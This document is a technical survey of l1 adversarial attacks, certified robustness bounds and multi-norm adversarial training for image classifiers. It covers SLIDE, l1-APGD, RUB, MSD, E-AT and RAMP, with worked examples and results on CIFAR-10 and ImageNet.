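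An obvious ℓ1 version of PGD would replace the sign step with the best ℓ1 step for the linearised loss, which changes only the pixel value with the steepest gradient. An attack of 100 such steps can change at most 100 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values, and often changes fewer because the same value can have the steepest gradient several times in a row. If the loss rises most when many values change together, the attack approaches that combination one value at a time.

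As with a single ℓ1 step, clipping at the pixel limits also wastes part of the budget, because a pixel that keeps receiving the whole step soon reaches black or white.

SLIDE, an attack by Tramèr and Boneh, deals with the first problem by spreading each step equally over a fixed fraction of the pixel values, those with the largest gradients. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran SLIDE with a fraction of 1% and a step of about a quarter of the total budget. For a CIFAR-10 image and an ℓ1 radius of 4, each step changes about 31 values by 0.033 each, or roughly eight brightness levels. SLIDE also skips values that have already reached their limit, and it projects the perturbation onto the ℓ1 ball after each step.

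This projection does not account for the pixel limits. Suppose a four-pixel image is (0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3), the ℓ1 radius is 0.4, and a step has produced the perturbation (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0). The ordinary projection gives (0.35, −0.05, 0, 0), but the first pixel can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches the maximum of 1. Clipping it leaves (0.2, −0.05, 0, 0), which uses only 0.25 of the allowed 0.4.

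In *Mind the box*, Croce and Hein instead project onto the part of the ℓ1 ball that respects the pixel limits. For a proposed perturbation v, the closest permitted perturbation has the entries

δᵢ = clip(sign(vᵢ)·max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), −xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ)

where the clip keeps pixel i between 0 and 1. The attacker lowers λ until the absolute changes add up to the radius, or sets it to zero if the clipped perturbation already fits. In the example, λ = 0.05 gives (0.2, −0.15, 0.05, 0). The part of the budget that the first pixel cannot use goes to the second and third pixels, and the total is exactly 0.4.

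Croce and Hein combined this projection with a step that adjusts how many pixels it changes as the attack runs. The resulting attack, ℓ1-APGD, showed that earlier work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness. Adversarial training with it produced the most ℓ1-robust classifier at the time. They also added an ℓ1 version of the Square attack to form ℓ1-AutoAttack.

An ℓ1 result can depend heavily on the attack, and no single ℓ1 attack is reliable enough to replace an ensemble. Shirian and colleagues attacked XCiT-S12, an image classifier trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, on 731 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly. At an ℓ1 radius of 20, SLIDE succeeded on 6.0% of them and ℓ1-APGD on 20.8%. But SLIDE was the stronger attack on ViT-B/16, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, with a success rate of 71.1% compared with 63.5% for ℓ1-APGD.

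Training on the better attack gives real protection against the known attacks. At an ℓ1 radius of 4, ℓ1-APGD reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 95.0% to 3.8%, while the accuracy of Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained network fell from 87.1% to 79.5%. At the usual radius of 12, the most ℓ1-robust CIFAR-10 model that Scionis and colleagues tested, which came from Jiang and colleagues, scored 52.0% under ℓ1-AutoAttack and 51.7% under the rival set of attacks.

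### How much ℓ1 attacks need large changes

ℓ1 attacks usually produce sparse perturbations, with large changes to few pixels. This could mean that sparse changes are the most harmful ones in the ball, or only that the attacks tend to move that way. Shirian and colleagues tested this by adding a second limit. The total change stayed at the ℓ1 radius, but no single pixel value could move by more than a cap c. They enforced both limits after every step with the projection above, after narrowing each pixel's range to at most c in either direction. In the four-pixel example, a cap of 0.15 gives (0.15, −0.15, 0.1, 0), which still uses the full budget of 0.4.

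They ran ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and a third attack, FMN, on six ordinary networks, with a radius of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and network, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. That cap was never larger than 32/255, or about an eighth of the pixel range. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate. The table gives some of the results for ℓ1-APGD.

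| Network | Tightest cap | Success, uncapped | Success, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% |

The capped perturbations were much more spread out. Shirian and colleagues measured this with the effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when k values change by the same amount. With the cap, its median nearly tripled and the largest single change fell by 80%. This was not simply because the capped attacks used less of the budget. Among perturbations with the same ℓ1 norm on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the median effective support was 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it, and the median largest change was 0.016 with the cap and 0.457 without it.

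The cap has to be enforced during the attack's search. When Shirian and colleagues ran the uncapped attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and then clipped the finished perturbations to 16/255, ℓ1-APGD had a success rate of 46.7%, 45 points lower than with the cap enforced during the search. FMN's success rate was 3.8%, 88 points lower. An evaluator who relied on clipping would have wrongly concluded that large changes were essential.

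Two of the table's rows show a higher success rate with the cap than without it. The uncapped search must have missed perturbations that it could have used, because every capped perturbation is also allowed in the uncapped attack. On ViT-B/16, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 78.8% of images with a cap of 32/255. The cap of 4/255 kept 85% of that success rate, compared with 106% of the uncapped rate. In a separate test on ResNet-50, a cap of 64/255 raised the success rate by four points when the attack ran once per image and by two points when it ran five times. The median of 97% therefore describes these attacks at their usual settings, and the share that a perfect attacker would keep may be lower.

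The caps explain part of the result. With a cap of 2/255 per value and an ℓ1 budget of 4, the attack must change at least 510 of the 3,072 values to use the whole budget. Such a perturbation lies inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, a quarter of the radius that developers usually train for on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks fail against faint changes to many pixels, so an ℓ1 attacker can use those instead of large changes to a few pixels.

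Adversarial training can remove this option. On the ℓ∞-trained XCiT networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD fell below 95% of its uncapped success at every cap tested, including the loosest, 64/255. Its remaining successes depended more on large changes, which ℓ∞ training does not cover. The tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success was 32/255 for Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained network and 64/255 for a network trained on several norms.

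SLIDE's results again differed. It kept all its success on the ImageNet XCiT network with a cap of 4/255, but it had succeeded on only about 44 images there. Each of its steps also changes about 1,500 values on ImageNet, so its perturbations were probably faint already. Sparsity is therefore common in successful ℓ1 attacks but necessary only against some networks, and a single attack does not reliably show which ones.

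### Surviving attacks and proving robustness

Even a strong attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. To prove that an image is safe, a developer needs a number that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the ball:

loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ proven upper bound

Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, developed an estimate of the maximum adversarial loss and a true upper bound on it. The estimate linearises the network's class scores and adds the radius times the dual norm of the gradient to each wrong label's lead over the true label. On 46 tabular datasets, they compared this estimate with the loss that PGD found. The estimate was higher in 99% of checks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 but in only 86% at a radius of 0.3, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound. Even where it was higher, it may still be below the true maximum,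 which can exceed the loss that PGD found.

Their true bound, the robust upper bound (RUB), applies to the ℓ1 ball. For a wrong label k, let D(δ) be the score of k minus the score of the true label. If D stays below zero throughout the ball for every wrong label, no permitted perturbation can change the classification. In a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, D is a constant plus a weighted sum of terms max(0, a), where each a is linear in δ. The bound follows in three steps:

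1. Keep the terms with positive weights. They are convex, which means that they curve upwards or stay straight.
2. In each term with a negative weight, replace max(0, a) with a if the unit is on at the original image, and with zero if it is off. Neither replacement ever exceeds max(0, a), and the weight is negative, so the new function is never smaller than D.
3. Find the maximum of the new function. It is convex, so its maximum over the ball lies at a corner. The corners of the ℓ1 ball are the perturbations that spend the whole radius on one pixel, up or down, so an image with n pixel values has 2n of them to check.

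For deeper networks, Bertsimas and colleagues repeat the replacement layer by layer. The method depends on the ℓ1 ball having few corners. For an MNIST image, the ℓ1 ball has 1,568 corners to check, whereas the ℓ∞ ball has 2⁷⁸⁴.

In a two-pixel example, D = max(0, 0.1 + δ₁) − 2·max(0, 0.1 + δ₂) − 0.25. The classifier is correct on the original image, where D is −0.35. Both units are on, and step 2 replaces the second term with −2(0.1 + δ₂). At an ℓ1 radius of 0.15, the highest value of the new function at a corner is −0.05, which proves that the image is safe. The true maximum of D is −0.10. At a radius of 0.2, the bound rises to +0.05 and no longer proves that the image is safe, although it still is, since the true maximum is −0.05. The worst perturbation at this radius changes both pixels by 0.1, so it isn't at a corner. The bound still covers it because the new function is never below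 D.

### The cost of the guarantee

Training with RUB means minimising the loss computed from these bounds. Bertsimas and colleagues did this for networks with three fully connected hidden layers of 200 units each. The table gives the percentage of test images for which they could prove that no perturbation within the ℓ1 radius changes the network's correct prediction.

| Training | MNIST, radius 2.8 | MNIST, radius 14 | CIFAR-10, radius 5.54 | CIFAR-10, radius 27.71 |
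|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 10.3% | 37.2% | 9.0% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ ball | 95.6% | 15.4% | 37.4% | 14.0% |
| RUB | 97.1% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 32.9% |

At a radius of 14 on MNIST, PGD-trained networks classified 96.7% of images correctly under the ℓ1 attacks that Bertsimas and colleagues tried, but only 15.4% of images could be proved safe. For RUB training the two figures were 96.3% and 89.8%. Bertsimas and colleagues selected networks separately for the two measurements, so each pair of figures may come from different networks. Even so, the gap for PGD training is far too large to tell whether the networks are robust or vulnerable. The bound may be loose, or the attacks may have missed failures. Even ordinary networks were 94.5% accurate under these attacks, so the attacks may well have been weak. RUB training narrows the gap because it trains on the bound, which pushes the network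 towards weights for which the bound is tight.

The bound ignores the pixel limits. It remains valid for real images, but it also covers many impossible ones, which makes it looser at large radii. At a radius of 14, for example, it has to cover a single pixel changing by 14, although a pixel scaled to the range from 0 to 1 can't change by more than 1.

Computation limits the method more severely. The network must process every corner for every training image, so memory use grows with the number of pixel values. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels would have about 300,000 corners. Because of the memory required, Bertsimas and colleagues did not train convolutional networks with RUB. On tabular data with few features, RUB training processed 65 batches per second, compared with 4.5 for PGD training. On the image collections it slowed to 4.8, compared with 3.7 for PGD and 473 for ordinary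 training.

The guarantees are also less useful because the networks are small and fully connected. On CIFAR-10, the RUB-trained networks classified only about 51% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 87.3% for the convolutional network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD.

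## Why robustness in one norm does not carry over to another

Adversarial training with multi-step attacks can make a classifier resist most attacks inside the norm ball it was trained on. An attacker who limits perturbations by a different norm can leave that ball without making a noticeable change. Training on several norms at once recovers much of the lost protection, but the classifier is less accurate against attacks in each norm than one trained on that norm alone.

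### The shapes of the balls

In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation can reach 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. But no single value can change by more than 0.031. In the ℓ1 ball with the usual radius of 12, the attacker can move twelve values across their whole range, which is enough to turn four black pixels white.

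Neither ball contains the other. The faint change to every value has an ℓ1 norm eight times the ℓ1 ball's limit, and the change to four pixels has an ℓ∞ norm 32 times the ℓ∞ ball's limit. The balls overlap, because changing 382 values by 8/255 each stays within both limits.

One ball would fit inside the other only if their radii were very different. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the condition for inputs with d values. The ℓ1 ball contains the ℓ∞ ball only if its radius is at least d times the ℓ∞ radius, here 96, and fits inside it only if its radius is at most the ℓ∞ radius, here 0.031. The usual ℓ2 ball, with a radius of 0.5, also extends outside both, because it allows a single value to change by 0.5 and a change spread evenly over the image to have an ℓ1 norm of 27.7.

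### The trade-off in a linear classifier

A perturbation of size ε lowers the margin of a linear classifier by at most ε times the dual norm of its weights, ‖w‖\*. An image with margin m therefore keeps its label as long as the perturbation is smaller than m/‖w‖\*. The table gives this limit for four classifiers with 100 inputs and an image with a margin of 1.

| Weights | ℓ∞ tolerance | ℓ2 tolerance | ℓ1 tolerance |
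|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 of 0.2, the rest 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| All 100 of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| One of 0.8, 36 of 0.1, the rest 0 | 0.23 | 1 | 1.25 |

All four classifiers tolerate the same ℓ2 change. The first relies on one input, so an ℓ∞ attacker has to change that input by its full value, and changing the other 99 has no effect. The third spreads its weight evenly, so an ℓ1 attacker gains little from changing any one input, but an ℓ∞ attacker can change all 100 slightly and the small effects add up.

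A short inequality covers every choice of weights. Each squared weight is at most that weight's size times the largest weight's size, so ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁·‖w‖∞. It follows that

(ℓ∞ tolerance) × (ℓ1 tolerance) ≤ (ℓ2 tolerance)²

With the ℓ2 tolerance fixed at 1, a classifier can tolerate ℓ1 changes of size 10 only if its ℓ∞ tolerance is 0.1 or less. The first three classifiers reach the limit because the non-zero weights within each are all equal. The fourth falls far short of the limit because its one large weight helps the ℓ1 attacker and its many small weights help the ℓ∞ attacker.

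The table assumes the image has a margin of 1 under all four sets of weights. On real data, the margin depends on which inputs carry information about the label. A nonlinear classifier may also have options that a linear one lacks.

### A problem in which no classifier resists both

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data the trade-off applies to every classifier, linear or not. They used a data model from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has two kinds of feature:

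- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is an independent normal variable with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With α = 2 and d = 10,000, η is 0.02. A single weak feature then predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of the sum of all the weak features matches the label 97.7% of the time.

By the theorem, any classifier's robust accuracies against perturbations in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2η and in an ℓ1 ball of radius 2 add up to at most 100%. Their average is therefore at most 50%, which a classifier can reach by always answering +1.

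Suppose p₀ is 0.95. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attacker, who can move x₀ by just 0.04, but 0% against the ℓ1 attacker, who can reverse x₀. A classifier that adds up the weak features has 97.6% accuracy against the ℓ1 attacker, who can shift the sum by only 2 when its average size is 200. Its accuracy falls to 2.3% against the ℓ∞ attacker, who can shift the sum by 400.

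The proof extends this to all classifiers by making two attacked examples indistinguishable:

1. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2yη from every weak feature. Their mean moves from yη to −yη, so they now have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. The strong feature stays as it was.
2. The ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature and leaves the weak ones alone.
3. Compare an example with label +1 after the ℓ∞ attack and an example with label −1 after the ℓ1 attack. In both, the strong feature is distributed as for +1 and the weak features as for −1.
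4. Whenever a classifier answers +1 on such an input, it is right about the first example and wrong about the second. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the two accuracies add up to exactly 100%. Better attacks within the same balls can only lower them.

The result depends on the radii, which let each attacker reverse one kind of feature completely but hardly affect the other. In the example, reversing all the weak features would take an ℓ1 norm of 400. Tramèr and Boneh also prove that a somewhat smaller ℓ∞ ball changes the conclusion. With α = 2, p₀ = 0.977 and an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5η, a nonlinear classifier can reach at least 65% accuracy against an attacker who may choose either norm, even if the ℓ1 radius grows to 3. But an attacker who may split the perturbation between the norms can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ radius and a third of the ℓ1 radius to set the strong feature and the mean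 of every weak feature to zero, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

The theorem also assumes that there are no other features. A feature that neither attacker could reverse would let the classifier resist both attacks, and photographs may contain such features. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that current classifiers rely on superficial image statistics that resemble the features in the theorem's distribution.

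### Cross-norm tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To measure the trade-off on images, Tramèr and Boneh trained each network against one norm, then attacked it in all of them. On MNIST they used radii of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly when the attacker can choose the most damaging norm for each image. It can't be higher than the lowest single-norm accuracy.

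| MNIST training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |

ℓ∞ training gave no protection at all against ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ1-trained and ℓ2-trained networks partly protected each other's norm but failed completely against ℓ∞.

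On CIFAR-10 the radii were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255, or 7.84, for ℓ1.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |

Tramèr and Boneh's conference slides list 96% accuracy without noise for the ℓ∞-trained network, but their paper lists that figure for the ordinary network.

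Some robustness did carry over here, mostly from ℓ1 to ℓ∞, perhaps partly because of the radii. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 budget can change 500 of an image's 3,072 values by the full ℓ∞ radius, so ℓ1 training can include faint changes to about a sixth of the image. On MNIST, the ℓ1 budget can change only 33 of 784 pixels by the full ℓ∞ radius.

The MNIST result also shows that a weak attack can hide where the protection from adversarial training ends. In the ℓ1 ball, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 66.9% accuracy against the gradient-based SLIDE attack but only 15.0% against the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients. In the ℓ2 norm, it kept 78.1% against PGD and 14.0% against the gradient-free Boundary Attack. A tester who used only gradient-based attacks would have concluded that ℓ∞ training protects against all three norms.

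Tramèr and Boneh traced the gradient masking to the network's first layer, where they found filters that compute functions such as 0.6·max(0, x − 0.3) of a pixel value x. For a black background pixel the output is zero, and an ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.3 can't raise it, so the filter is an effective defence in the ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ1 attacker can brighten the same pixel to 1 and raise the output to 0.42. But the filter's gradient is zero for every x below 0.3, so the attacker can't use it to find which pixels to brighten.

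Some researchers had described the ℓ∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues as overfitted to that norm. Tramèr and Boneh consider this description somewhat unfair, since the network does exactly what it was trained to do.

### Training on several norms at once

A developer who expects attacks in several norms can train against perturbations from the union of the norm balls. Combining separately trained networks is not a safe alternative, because an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of perturbation, may be robust to neither, as Tramèr and Boneh point out.

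"Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" proposes two ways to train a single network against several norms. Both run a separate attack in every norm for each training image. Average training minimises the average loss over all the resulting perturbed images, while maximum training uses only the perturbed image with the highest loss. Maximum training matches an attacker who picks the worst norm, and it did slightly better in the paper's tests. On CIFAR-10, it gave 65.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 62.5% under ℓ1 attacks, and 61.1% when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under both.

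Without a trade-off, a single network could have matched the specialised networks' accuracies of 71.0% and 66.2%, and its union accuracy could have reached 66.2%. The trade-off therefore lowered union accuracy by about five points. The loss was much larger on MNIST, where the best union accuracy was 52.4%, compared with a possible 71.8%, partly because networks trained on all three norms again learned thresholds that mask gradients.

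On CIFAR-10 these networks reached 100% training accuracy under both kinds of perturbation but did worse on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they found no features that resist both attacks. Still, the networks tended to classify the same images correctly under both attacks, since the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 accuracies was 64.1%, only three points above the union accuracy.

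Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate attacks with one search that can change norms along the way. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbed image.
2. Take the steepest step for each of the three norms. For ℓ1, spread the step over several values.
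3. Project each of the three results back onto the ball of its own norm.
4. Compute the loss of each result and continue from the one with the highest loss.

The perturbation always lies inside at least one ball, but changing norms can undo earlier progress. For example, if the search has changed one value by 0.3 in the ℓ1 ball and then takes an ℓ∞ step, projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 cuts that change to 0.1. The search takes that step only if it still gives the highest loss.

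On MNIST, with the same radii as Tramèr and Boneh used, MSD had a union accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for maximum training and 34.9% for average training. On CIFAR-10, MSD's accuracy was 48.0% for ℓ∞ (radius 0.03), 64.3% for ℓ2 (radius 0.5), 53.0% for ℓ1 (radius 12) and 47.0% for the union. Average training reached 40.6% for the union and maximum training 34.9%, the reverse of their order on MNIST.

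Maini and colleagues found the two older methods hard to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings they tried for maximum training gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. They got reasonable results from the older methods only after enlarging the ℓ1 ball for average training and restarting the ℓ1 attack more often for maximum training. On CIFAR-10, their network trained on ℓ1 alone had 7.9% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. It resisted the ℓ1 search used in training but not gradient-free attacks in the same ball, so a weak ℓ1 search was part of the problem in these early experiments.

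Croce and Hein later compared the methods on CIFAR-10 by testing them against the stronger APGD attacks. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with each method and averaged the results over three runs. The radii were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The times come from a separate experiment in which they continued training an ℓ∞-robust network.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
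|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% | – |
| ℓ1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% | – |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Maximum | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| One random norm per batch | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
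| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

Maximum training was less accurate than the specialist for each norm, by 2.4 points under ℓ∞ attacks, 2.7 under ℓ2 and 10.9 under ℓ1, but its union accuracy was twice that of the best specialist. It took three times as long as single-norm training because it runs three attacks. MSD took only twice as long as single-norm training because its three candidate steps share one gradient.

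MSD no longer has a clear lead over maximum training in this table. This may be because both methods used a better ℓ1 search, but the two groups also used different tests.

### Two norms that cover those in between

The last row shows E-AT, Croce and Hein's extreme-norm adversarial training. It never uses ℓ2 perturbations, yet its ℓ2 accuracy is only 2.3 points below the ℓ2 specialist's.

The inequality for linear classifiers, which limits the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ tolerances for a given ℓ2 tolerance, also explains why this can work. An image that tolerates ℓ∞ changes up to ε∞ and ℓ1 changes up to ε₁ must also tolerate ℓ2 changes up to at least √(ε∞·ε₁). With ε∞ = 8/255 and ε₁ = 12, this is about 0.61, more than the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Croce and Hein give a more exact formula that also covers the other norms between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For ℓ2 it gives 0.614, although they print 0.6178.

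The formula describes the largest ℓ2 ball inside the convex hull of the two balls, which consists of both balls and all points on straight lines between them. A linear classifier that is safe in both balls is safe in the whole hull. For an arbitrary classifier, safety in both balls guarantees nothing outside their union, and the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union has a radius of only 0.22. A perturbation just larger than this can leave the union by changing one value by slightly more than 8/255 and every other value by about one brightness level.

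The usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lies between the union's radius of 0.22 and the hull's 0.61, so E-AT's success depends on how nearly linear a network is around its images. Croce and Hein tested this by training networks with several pairs of radii, from 16/255 in ℓ∞ and 6 in ℓ1 to 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 24 in ℓ1. The networks' ℓ2 robustness was almost the same for every pair, as the hull predicts, whereas the union predicts radii from 0.13 to 0.44.

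Tramèr and Boneh had tested the hull in another way, by attacking their CIFAR-10 network with mixtures of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. The mixtures divide one budget between the two norms and so fill the convex hull. Accuracy was 61.1% against the union and 58.0% against the mixtures. Tramèr and Boneh describe the mixtures as no stronger than the union, which is only approximately true here.

E-AT needs only two norms, so it can use one per batch and take no more compute than single-norm training. It uses the norm with the higher recent robust error more often. If the robust error is 60% for ℓ1 and 40% for ℓ∞, 60% of the batches use ℓ1.

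Croce and Hein also used E-AT to fine-tune networks that others had trained against a single norm. The most robust ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network they tried had 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only 8.1% under ℓ1. Three epochs of E-AT raised its ℓ1 accuracy to 58.3% and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy to 54.3%. On ImageNet, with radii of 4/255, 2 and 255, one epoch raised the union accuracy of an XCiT network from 2.7% to 26.7%. Its clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0% and its ℓ∞ accuracy from 41.7% to 36.4%.

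ℓ∞-trained networks have probably learned something useful against ℓ1 attacks, since such brief fine-tuning would otherwise be unlikely to work. Croce and Hein report that the same fine-tuning gave an ordinary network uncompetitive robustness and low clean accuracy. The features that resist ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks therefore seem to overlap more on photographs than in Tramèr and Boneh's data model, although the 11-point loss in ℓ∞ accuracy shows that the two kinds of robustness still conflict.

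### Multi-norm training from 2024 to 2026

Jiang and Singh (2024) observed that an ℓ∞-trained network loses much of its ℓ∞ robustness after one epoch of training on ℓ1 examples, and they designed *RAMP* to reduce this drop. RAMP makes an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 version of each image and trains on whichever has the higher loss. For images whose ℓ∞ version the network already classifies correctly, it also penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the two versions. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To protect clean accuracy, RAMP also runs ordinary training alongside and adds the parts of its updates that agree with the adversarial ones.

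A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP on CIFAR-10 reached 44.6% union accuracy under AutoAttack, with 81.2% clean accuracy. This union accuracy is only slightly above the 44.0% that Croce and Hein measured for maximum training in a different experiment. RAMP reached higher union accuracies when it started from networks already robust in one norm, up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, which is two to three points above Croce and Hein's best.

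Jiang and Singh also criticise E-AT for not adapting to other radii, and the hull gives a reason for concern. *S2O* (2026), a paper on penalising statistical dependence among a network's weights, reports the best union accuracy so far for this method combined with RAMP's framework at two such sets of radii. The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 radii are 2/255, 0.5 and 12 in the first set and 8/255, 1.5 and 12 in the second. For a linear classifier, the hull guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.31 in the first case and 0.61 in the second, so training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ alone may not cover the ℓ2 ball in either.

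Another recent paper, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), divides the task within one model by using a mixture of experts, a network with several specialised parts and a router that weights them differently for each image. On CIFAR-100 its union accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for ERMC and 15.2% for MSD, two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 39.7%, compared with 37.5% for ERMC and 35.8% for MSD. These gains did not reduce clean accuracy or robustness in any single norm. Still, an attacker who can choose the norm fools this network on more than four in five CIFAR-100 images.

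Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 together remains in use, for example in the ImageNet experiments of *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026). Researchers don't always mean the same thing by union accuracy. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union" as the average of the accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. A network with 40% accuracy under one attack and 60% under the other would score 50%, but its accuracy against an attacker who can choose the norm is at most 40%. The average also leaves out ℓ1, the norm against which ℓ∞-trained networks are usually least robust.

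Most published robust models are trained on one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points lower than accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone. ℓ1 attacks were consistently the most damaging for the ℓ∞-trained models. Accuracy averaged over the norms was only 12.3 points lower, so reporting that average would have hidden almost half of the gap. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the gap for ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks was 40 to 58 points. The size of the gap depends on the models, the attacks, and the ℓ1 radius that the tester chooses.

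### Training and testing at different radii

Changing the radius also changes the perturbation set, even within the same norm. Balls of one norm are nested, so a network that is safe for an image at 8/255 is also safe for it at every smaller radius. However, training at the largest feasible radius reduces accuracy at smaller radii and on clean images.

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) measured this by training networks with PGD at five ℓ∞ radii and testing each network at all five. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, where a radius of zero means clean images.

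| Training radius | Test: 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

The protection extends beyond the training radius. The network trained at 1/255 had 51.0% accuracy at four times that radius, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary network. But at a test radius of 8/255, it was less than half as accurate as the network trained at 8/255. Training at the largest radius lowered accuracy by 11 points on clean images and 6.5 points at 1/255.

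Hou and Liu repeated the test with a larger network and on two further datasets, giving 30 combinations of network, dataset and test radius. The network trained at the matching radius was the most accurate in 24 of them. In the other six, the network trained at the next larger radius was best, by at most 1.6 points. A developer who has to guess the radius therefore loses less accuracy under attack with one that is somewhat too large than with one that is too small, although training at a larger radius always reduced accuracy on clean images.

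The radius can also affect what kind of classifier a network becomes. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified transformer, an architecture that learns how much attention to give each part of an image. At small radii, adversarial training proceeds much like ordinary training. At moderate radii, the perturbations cancel the updates that would teach the network to favour informative parts, and it behaves like a linear model. Their upper bound on the robust error is

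exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/‖μ‖₂)²)

Here C is a constant, d is the number of values in each part, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, τ is the radius and ‖μ‖₂ is the strength of the signal. As the radius approaches the strength of the signal, the bound rises to 1 and no longer limits the error. The result applies to an artificial data model. A rising upper bound also doesn't prove that the error rises, though experiments such as Hou and Liu's show that it does.

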